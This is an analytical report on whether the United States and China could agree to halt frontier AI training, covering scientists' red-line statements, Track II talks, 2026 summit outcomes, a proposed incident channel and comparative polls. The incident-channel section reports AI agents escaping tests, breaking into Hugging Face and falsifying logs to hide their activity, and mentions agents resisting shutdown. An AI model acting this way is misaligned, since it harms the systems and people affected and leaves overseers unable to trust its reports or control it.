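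A fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the statement in both languages.

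Under the London proposal, governments and developers would agree on thresholds of cyber capability that "trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", and would put them in a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. Crossing a threshold would delay a model's release, but the developer could go on training.

The cyber danger discussed in London also differed from the one in Beijing, which matters for the mutual-fear test. The Beijing line covered any AI that attacks autonomously. In London the worry was that abilities once confined to states were reaching everyone else. Two governments can share that worry while keeping their own tools, so controls on release and access would suit them both. A halt to training would be a different bargain, because it would also limit what each could build for itself.

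The English and Chinese versions of the London statement do not quite match. The English version defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. A criminal gang hacking under contract to an intelligence service arguably fits only the English definition. The English version also puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese version at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences do little harm in an appeal by scientists, but in a treaty the differing definitions could decide whether a trigger had occurred.

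At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, recommended the Beijing red lines to ministers. He also proposed protocols for when a system crosses a risk threshold, with responses such as more safety research, assurances and human oversight "until proven safe".

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the 2025 session of the United Nations General Assembly, urges governments to reach an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. According to the campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations support it. The call names no specific lines, which probably made it easier to sign. Participants in a follow-up discussion tried to fill that gap and raised seven areas, listed in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). Besides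 weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, they included autonomous weapons, critical infrastructure, large-scale manipulation, and human rights and justice. Several of these concern how people use AI, so a halt to training would be poorly suited to addressing them.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a separate Track II dialogue, mainly about AI in national security. They have met in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

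The two teams found early on that they lacked common definitions, so they wrote two glossaries, one American and one Chinese. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American experts say they drew on government publications where they could, but that none of their definitions is official. China Daily calls the result a shared glossary, which makes it sound more settled than it is. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua who took part, told the newspaper that the purpose was also to learn "why we define things differently". Understanding those differences is useful preparation for negotiating a trigger, though the negotiators would still have to choose one definition.

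The participants agreed that humans should remain in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Brookings (2025) notes that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in November 2024.

Members of both delegations have also written about terrorists and criminals, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. According to ThinkTankWeekly's digest of the essays, also titled *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026), they argue that AI is cheap and easy to obtain, so traditional arms control cannot easily keep it from people planning cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation. They conclude that the two governments need shared safety guidelines and channels for communicating in a crisis, remedies that again fall well short of a halt. The London signatories expressed the same fear, but this group includes more security specialists.

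### Which technical work rivals can share

A halt would require the two countries to do some technical work together, and that work could leak capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any joint project could advance the world's most capable AI, help the rival more than one's own country, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

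They apply these questions to four areas: verification (ways to confirm a claim about a system or a data centre), protocols (agreed procedures and standards), shared infrastructure, and evaluations of what models can do. They find verification and protocols less challenging than the other two, but they don't advise rivals to avoid shared infrastructure or evaluations.

Verification is well suited to cooperation because it can often be limited to claims that both sides already know about. Confirming how much computing power a training run used, for example, is unlikely to teach anyone to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. One practical risk is that an inspector in a data centre may learn about its hardware and security systems. Another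 is that a state that helps to design the checking mechanism could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such mechanisms in the open and paying outsiders to find faults.

Protocols are well suited to cooperation because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Examples include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and deciding what to do when a model crosses one, which is essentially drafting a trigger for a halt.

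If they are right, the hardest step in a joint halt would be establishing that a model has crossed the threshold. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand depends on protocols, and confirming afterwards that data centres have stopped depends on verification. Establishing the crossing requires an evaluation, which for weapons or cyberattack would make a state reveal more than the other two steps would.

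These are expert judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. All 22 authors gave Western institutions as their affiliations, so this is one side's view of what is safe to share. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua CISS article by Dong, offers some support from the Chinese side. Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work out which capabilities need testing and how independent checks could avoid exposing trade secrets or a model's trained parameters.

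### Who signed, and who listens to them

Four of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley Park worked at Chinese institutions. At the Shanghai meeting in 2025, 15 of the 32 signatories came from the Chinese side, according to the lists IDAIS published. Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody on the lists for those first four meetings gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

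The Chinese signatories seem to be closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs. Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-linked institute that tests models for hazardous content. No American signatory held a comparable position. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS reports another session with senior Chinese officials in 2025 but no similar session with American officials.

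Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the statement, also met Politburo member Chen Jining and a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not specify which AI risks they discussed. Such access has some value, but officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

The Beijing red lines also appear in later Chinese policy. TC260's framework of September 2024 mentions self-replication, weapons and automated cyberattack. But the same committee had already warned developers about similar dangers, and about deception, in its requirements of February 2024, shortly before the Beijing meeting. The scientists may have been repeating what Chinese regulators already thought, or both may have drawn on the same research.

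The early-warning thresholds have a similar history. The director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-funded institute, proposed yellow and red lines at a conference in July 2024, two months before researchers from the lab signed the statement in Venice. The lab now evaluates models against red lines and early-warning indicators. Human control of nuclear launch decisions is the best example of an unofficial agreement that later became official, although the order of events doesn't prove that the presidents got the idea from the experts.

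China now also has the kind of institution the Venice signatories wanted states to support. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. An official of the state planning commission has confirmed that the association's founders had government support. The association gives some of the experts more regular access to officials, but nothing yet indicates that they have used it to argue for a halt.

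People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend a meeting about its dangers, so their agreement is not very surprising. Successive statements are not independent evidence either, because some of the same names appear in them. Tian Tian, Xu Wei and Pan Xudong all signed in Shanghai and are also named in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a separate international document on AI safety.

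Gardels edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, he argues that companies and security establishments have put AI development in the hands of the most ambitious and least cautious, and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can correct this. He cites the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957, and credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among others. However, not every signatory is disinterested, since some run or work for AI companies.

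His argument is still a fair reply on one point. A panel chosen for its knowledge of AI may be more informative than a representative one about how likely a catastrophe is, which is p in the two-state model. But the mutual-fear test also needs g, what their governments would gain by continuing alone, and the scientists have no special knowledge of that.

*From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) makes the more modest claim that Brookings' own talks let participants explore new problems before governments have fully worked out their positions. Participants have kept meeting out of "mutual interest, not mutual trust". On that view, the experts do not need to be representative, because their job is to find out what the governments might one day agree on.

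Before an international meeting on AI governance in 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first, and that only governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first.

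## What have the two governments agreed about AI dangers?

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety in Britain. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, either deliberately or by accident. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised to keep talking and to support research, but did not commit to stopping anything.

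The same month, Washington and Beijing recognised the need for formal bilateral talks, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but each side also complained about the other. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector, such as export controls on chips.

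Brookings calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes the staff on both sides as generalists without the technical capacity to deal with frontier models, and gives this as the main reason the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Little followed the meeting apart from the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions in November 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

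### Beijing, May 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026, but at first only China announced a result. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit doesn't mention AI, though it covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least 17 billion dollars a year in farm purchases and a shared position on Iranian nuclear weapons.

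Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed the talks in television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Bessent said the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". This is the closest American officials have come, in their public statements about the talks, to naming a danger that both governments fear and neither could exploit. But the protocol, like the controls the IDAIS scientists proposed in London, would limit who gets the models and leave both states free to train better ones.

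Non-state actors can download open-weight models, so a protocol of this kind would need a rule about which models developers may publish. Brookings lists how to approach open-source models among the issues the two sides still have to address, along with Chinese access to American models and the link to chip export controls.

Trump was less sure about restrictions. He told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. He said he wanted some, but that it was hard to impose them "when we are competing with each other".

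In July the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to the Beijing News (2026). American officials were planning talks for September under Bessent. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Bessent aimed for somewhat more, proposing in September that the two sides agree on the leading dangers. He named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, especially in cyber.

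### Washington, September 2026

The Washington summit of 24–25 September produced the first AI measures that both governments announced. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments agreed to the incident channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

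The two governments differed over what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use his term. China's reply was polite but did not commit it to the term. According to Al Bayan (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed.

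Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" ("SI") for systems far more capable than people, but Trump's officials use it for AI in general. A rule about SI in an agreement could therefore cover software that armed forces already use or only systems that don't exist yet, depending on which meaning applies.

The leaders also described the danger differently. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop America's progress because it was so far ahead, and that he intended to keep the lead. If he meant it, he sees Chinese talk of safety at least partly as a tactic, and a proposal for a joint halt would confirm his suspicion.

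### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, before the third summit of the year, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He warned against illusions about their differences.

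Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent gave CNBC the most specific account so far of an AI commitment under Trump. He said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Rediff, 2026). He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's headline, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), rightly attributes the claim to him.

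Bessent's two sentences describe different rules. The first covers any military decision, which would include a drone choosing a target. The second covers only "major" actions, and he did not say what makes an action major. Being "involved" could also mean approving each strike or just switching the system on. Either way, the understanding limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict training.

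The Chinese readouts do not confirm it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official report in English, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's fuller Chinese report has the same sentence and also quotes Trump as naming super intelligence, agriculture and energy among the fields in which the two countries should cooperate more. Neither version mentions military decisions. Both present the line about human control as Xi's statement, not as an agreement. The agreement they both record is to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

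Bessent could still be right about the military understanding, because readouts leave things out. According to the Chinese readout, the presidents also exchanged views on international and regional issues, but it doesn't list them. In May, Beijing announced a dialogue that the White House fact sheet omitted, and the dialogue turned out to be real. But Xi's general phrase doesn't confirm the military understanding, because a government could argue that an autonomous weapon is under human control if a commander chose to launch it.

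The lists of delegates also give little support to Bessent's account. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese report, names foreign, finance and economic officials on both sides but no defence minister. The leaders could have agreed on a principle without a defence minister present, though someone from the armed forces would eventually have to explain what that principle means.

On 20 November Trump went further than he had in May or September, telling reporters at the White House, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that there were no details about what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The day before, he had told NBC that both leaders thought at least some minimal limits would be good. When asked what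 "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

In his speech at the APEC summit, he had also rejected any "globalist" regulation and anything else that might control or restrain SI (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). He may not consider guardrails between two countries globalist, but a halt to frontier training would directly restrain the technology.

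Some Chinese observers doubt that Trump intends to give up anything. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan suggests that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. At the same press conference, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" and signalled that restrictions on advanced chips would stay. In the two-state model, this is a government that accepts some pL but still values g highly.

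The leaders next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, as both confirmed in September. That would be an obvious occasion for them to say what the guardrails are. They might also do so in the action plan agreed in Shenzhen, although Xinhua does not connect that plan with AI.

### What an incident channel would do

An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to tell another that an AI system has done something dangerous. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step, escapes from a test at an American company and disables a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers but can't tell whether it was an accident or an attack. If they mistake it for an attack, Beijing may retaliate. Washington could use the channel to quickly admit the accident and explain how to block the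 agent.

Chinese specialists want the channel for much the same reason. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China warns that the other side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. She thinks a sweeping cooperation framework is unrealistic and prefers narrow measures where interests overlap, including joint exercises and communication about incidents.

Recent accidents have made the scenario less hypothetical. VOA cites a Reuters report that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Falsified logs also weaken the channel, because a company can't promptly report what its agents have hidden from it.

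The specialists VOA interviewed broadly agree on what the channel would cover:

- Triolo expects notification when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command and control, the systems and procedures for ordering or preventing a nuclear strike, she thinks word should reach both leaders quickly.

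Deliberate attacks are harder to handle than accidents. A government that had ordered an attack would have a strong reason to use the channel to call it an accident, so the other government would want evidence, such as the agent's logs or a technical account of the fault. But that evidence might reveal how the model works or how the sender detected the problem. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

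### Who would run it

Neither government has an obvious office for notifying the other of serious AI incidents. Triolo points out that both would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report such incidents. They would then have to agree on the threshold for telling the other country. He suggests that technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies handle the notifications.

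The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, CAISI knows most about evaluating frontier models, but its arrangements with companies are voluntary and it can't block a release. The National Security Agency has more power and strong technical skills, but it is an intelligence agency, so it and Chinese officials would be wary of each other. Bessent, who leads the dialogue, has a small staff at the Treasury, which has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director also wants a leading role, and Trump recently replaced its head.

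A June 2026 executive order created a classified process for evaluating models with advanced cyber capabilities. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The process is voluntary and mainly covers cyber risks, so it might not apply to an incident involving a pathogen or an agent that resists shutdown.

China's foreign ministry, internet regulator, industry and science ministries, security services and army can all claim authority over AI dangers. How they will work with the new China AI Safety and Development Association is not settled, and the Asia Society finds that none of these bodies has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

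The Asia Society argues that this shortage of capable institutions may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust, although it accepts that mistrust is fundamental. That seems right for an incident channel, which both governments want but which needs knowledgeable staff to operate it. The argument is less convincing for a halt, because a well-staffed agency could recognise a dangerous model and still fail to persuade its president to stop training.

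### Notification thresholds and halt triggers

A notification threshold is how serious an incident must be before one government has to tell the other about it. A trigger for a halt might be based on the same kind of event, but it should be set much higher because a mistaken halt would do far more harm than a mistaken notification.

If officials think there is a one in twenty chance that a strange intrusion came from an American company's AI agent, calling Beijing is probably worthwhile, since a false alarm would only waste an hour and cause some embarrassment. Stopping every frontier training run in both countries on the same evidence would be excessive. A notification threshold can therefore be low and a little vague, whereas a halt trigger needs strong evidence and careful wording.

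Using one threshold for both could also weaken the channel. Companies and officials will report accidents more readily if the report leads to a technical conversation. If it might shut down their own programme for months, they have a reason to delay, investigate longer or classify the event as something else.

The specialists' examples all involve harm that has already happened or an agent that has already escaped. They do not cover dangerous capabilities found in testing, such as a new model's ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Under Triolo's or Chan's description, a laboratory's discovery of such a capability would not require anyone to call, because no foreign hospital would have lost power and no website would have been breached. Yet help with mass-casualty weapons is the danger on which the two governments' published concerns match most closely. The exchange of testing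 practices that Bessent promised would do more to detect it, but only if the two sides also exchanged results.

### What the published agreements leave out

InfoCom (2026), a Greek outlet, observed after the September summit that the incident channel had no start date, no list of incidents that would justify using it and no description of the information each side would share. Bessent's later speech described the channel's purpose but did not provide those details. The published accounts of the Shenzhen understanding also do not define a major military action, and Trump's reply to NBC suggests that the leaders had left definitions aside altogether.

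They also describe no capability threshold at which either government must act, and no means of verification. The lack of verification may be tolerable for a channel that carries voluntary warnings. The military understanding is more vulnerable to cheating, because neither country is likely to let the other inspect the software in its weapons.

None of the commitments that officials have described requires a company or a government to stop training a model. Bessent's protocol concerns access, his testing practices concern release, and the military understanding concerns use. The "joint guardrails" could include a rule on training, since nobody has said what they are.

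Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree on. He argues that America leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. For the near term, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has the similarly modest aim of getting each government to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

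## How worried are experts and the public in each country?

Surveys measure worry more directly than official texts, which show only the dangers a government is willing to name. Surveys are most useful for comparing two countries when both populations answer the same question at about the same time. Differences between separate national polls are harder to interpret because they may come from the wording, the date or who answered.

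### The same questions in both countries

The most comparable evidence across countries comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, the researchers surveyed about 1,000 adults online in each of 47 countries, matching the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region where they could. They had the questions translated into each language, then back into English by different translators to check that the meaning was unchanged.

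They asked "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes of AI" and listed 13 outcomes, including hacking, job loss and misinformation. They also asked respondents whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks for them personally. The table combines their results with figures from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's summaries for China (2025) and the United States.

| Answer | China | United States |
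|---|---|---|
| At least moderately concerned about negative outcomes | 67% | 75% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 10% | 45% |
| Accept or approve of AI | 92% | 54% |
| AI regulation is needed | 63% | 72% |
| Current safeguards are sufficient | 69% | 29% |
| Want laws and action against AI-generated misinformation | 86% | 85% |

The first row comes closest to measuring shared fear. Most people in both countries are concerned, Americans somewhat more so. With random samples of this size, the 8-point gap would have a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

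But the row is weak evidence about the fears that matter for a halt, because none of the 13 outcomes is loss of control, a mass-casualty weapon or human extinction. Gillespie and colleagues also randomly assigned each respondent to one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring and promotion. Someone thinking about a hospital's diagnostic software could be very concerned about inaccurate results without ever having considered an AI that resists shutdown.

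The row also doesn't show how strong the concern is, because it combines all answers from "to a moderate extent" upwards. Two countries could have the same percentage even if people in one were much more worried. People in different countries may also use the same scale differently, and back-translation can't correct for that.

### Why optimism does not measure fear

The gap is much wider, at 34 points, on whether benefits outweigh risks. People often cite results like this to show that the Chinese are relaxed about AI. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, for example, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks.

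However, a question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks measures expected benefits and perceived danger together. Two people who both see a 5 per cent chance of disaster may give opposite answers if one expects AI to cure diseases and double her income and the other expects to lose his job.

The Chinese answers fit this pattern. Since 67 per cent were concerned about something on the list and only 10 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, at least 57 per cent were concerned without thinking the risks greater. The equivalent minimum for the United States is 30 per cent. Across all 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues found large differences in how people viewed the benefits but few in how they viewed the risks.

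Acceptance is an equally poor guide to how worried people are. In a statistical model of why people trust AI, expected benefits had a weight of 0.23 and concern about risks only −0.08. People who see a use for AI tend to accept it even if they worry about it. China's 92 per cent acceptance therefore shows mainly that people there find AI useful.

The same caution applies to American pessimism. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on its 2026 survey of 32 countries, reports that 35 per cent of Americans think AI's impact on society today is negative and 10 per cent think it is positive, while most call it mixed. Americans were also the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. People with these views may well want AI to slow down, but for reasons unrelated to the dangers proposed as triggers.

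### How likely people think catastrophe is

The closest thing to a matched survey of the two countries on AI catastrophe covers only Chinese students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited them through online forums open only to each university's current members and adapted most of their questions from American polls.

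One question was about how much the students worried that AI might one day endanger humanity. About 17 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that AI could pose a threat of extinction, and 64 per cent disagreed. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. The figure was 46 per cent in another 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, quoted in the discussion under the forum post *New survey*.

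That looks like a gap of nearly 30 points between the two countries, but elite students also differ from the general public within the United States. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two American surveys that asked, in identical words, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed. In 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did, which is also a gap of about 30 points. The question is different and the Harvard sample is small, so these figures can't be used to correct the Chinese ones. But they suggest that much of the apparent difference between China and America could be a difference between students and everyone else.

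Answers also depend on which risks AI is compared with. The students Corvino and Li surveyed ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 of them a nearly identical question online in April 2023. But when Corvino and Li asked the students which risks *from AI* were most concerning, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

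### Whether people want a pause

People can fear AI but oppose stopping it, or want it stopped out of dislike rather than fear. Support for a pause should therefore be considered separately from worry about AI.

When Corvino and Li asked the students about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, 43 per cent opposed it and 35 per cent supported it. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organisation run by the scientist Zeng Yi, put a similar question to a Chinese sample. Corvino and Li report that 27 per cent of that sample supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and about 6 per cent supported a pause on all research into large models. Far more, 91 per cent, wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

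Americans were more favourable. In YouGov's 2023 polls, between 58 and 61 per cent supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. The wording may also have raised support overall. A commenter under *New survey* pointed out that the question mentioned 1,000 technology leaders who had signed a letter in favour of a pause, but no opponents. Rethink Priorities changed "1,000" to "some" and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

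These questions are all about whether to stop now, without new evidence of danger, rather than whether to halt once such evidence appears. A student who opposed a pause in 2024 might support one after a model had helped an amateur make a pathogen. An American who supported a six-month pause might oppose a halt with no fixed end.

### What specialists think

There is less evidence on experts. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The survey is one of those behind Roussel and colleagues' estimate of p, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also cites it. The 38 per cent came from many countries, so the figure can't show whether Chinese and American researchers differ. Their answers also assumed that somebody develops AI that outperforms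 humans at every task, so a researcher who thinks such AI is centuries away could be among the 38 per cent without being worried about any model now in training.

Zeng's centre also surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields. Of these, 76 per cent thought it was possible to achieve "strong AI", a term the centre used for everything from human-level AI to superintelligence. This figure does not measure how worried they were about it.

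Any difference in concern between American and Chinese experts might partly reflect what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If fewer Chinese than American researchers have encountered these ideas, lower concern among Chinese researchers could reflect unfamiliarity rather than a considered judgment that the risk is low. Such a gap might close quickly, since researchers can read each other's papers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject.

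### Sampling, caution, translation and timing

Online surveys miss people who are not online, and in China these are disproportionately old and rural. Matching the sample to the population by age, gender and region does not solve this, because the villagers who join a survey panel may be unusually educated. Across all countries in the KPMG study, half of respondents had a university education, far above the proportion among Chinese adults, and these respondents were somewhat more accepting of AI. If the Chinese sample was similarly educated, it would exaggerate Chinese enthusiasm for AI. Corvino and Li warn that their results can't be extended beyond the two universities.

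Political caution is another problem. The students answered anonymously but gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, and WeChat accounts are linked to real identities. Corvino and Li think fear of repercussions may have affected the answers to two questions in particular. About 85 per cent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both majorities match official policy. The effect of caution on answers about catastrophe is harder to guess, because Chinese officials praise AI's benefits and also warn that it must stay under human control.

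Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. Chinese uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", so a respondent who says that AI *anquan* matters might be thinking of a system that escapes its operators, a leak of personal data or a foreign cyberattack. Corvino and Li translate a phrase from a 2024 Communist Party decision as "AI safety oversight systems" and take it as a sign that China is treating the risks more seriously. "AI security oversight systems" would be equally correct but would suggest different risks. They also had difficulty translating "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on a vast scale, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI", which could make respondents think of the newest chatbot.

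All the surveys that allow comparison between the two countries are also out of date. The American polls on extinction and a pause were conducted in 2023 and the student survey in 2024, and the KPMG fieldwork ended in January 2025. They all predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Those incidents may have raised concern in both countries, but not necessarily equally, since they involved American companies' models. People in China could have become more afraid of AI in general or only of American AI.

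### How far opinion constrains each government

Surveys of the public are relevant to a halt only if leaders respond to what people want. Even accurate surveys would not show how the two governments see p, L or g.

Public support did not change policy in at least one clear case in the United States. Most Americans in the 2023 polls supported a six-month pause, but no pause followed. Roussel and colleagues, who think rising concern makes cooperation more feasible, concede that it does not necessarily change policy. A poll answer commits the respondent to nothing, and an official can safely ignore a view that few people vote on.

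American opinion is also mixed. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that only 22 per cent considered it not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, reports that 33 per cent of respondents preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible after considering the threat of Chinese leadership, a 14 per cent increase on their first answer. The same group found that 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. The group's politics may have skewed the exact figures, but the direction of the results is plausible.

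In a stag hunt, such distrust alone could prevent a halt. The American public could favour slowing AI and still attack a president for signing a deal with Beijing. A narrower deal may find support more easily. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 59 per cent of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20 per cent did not.

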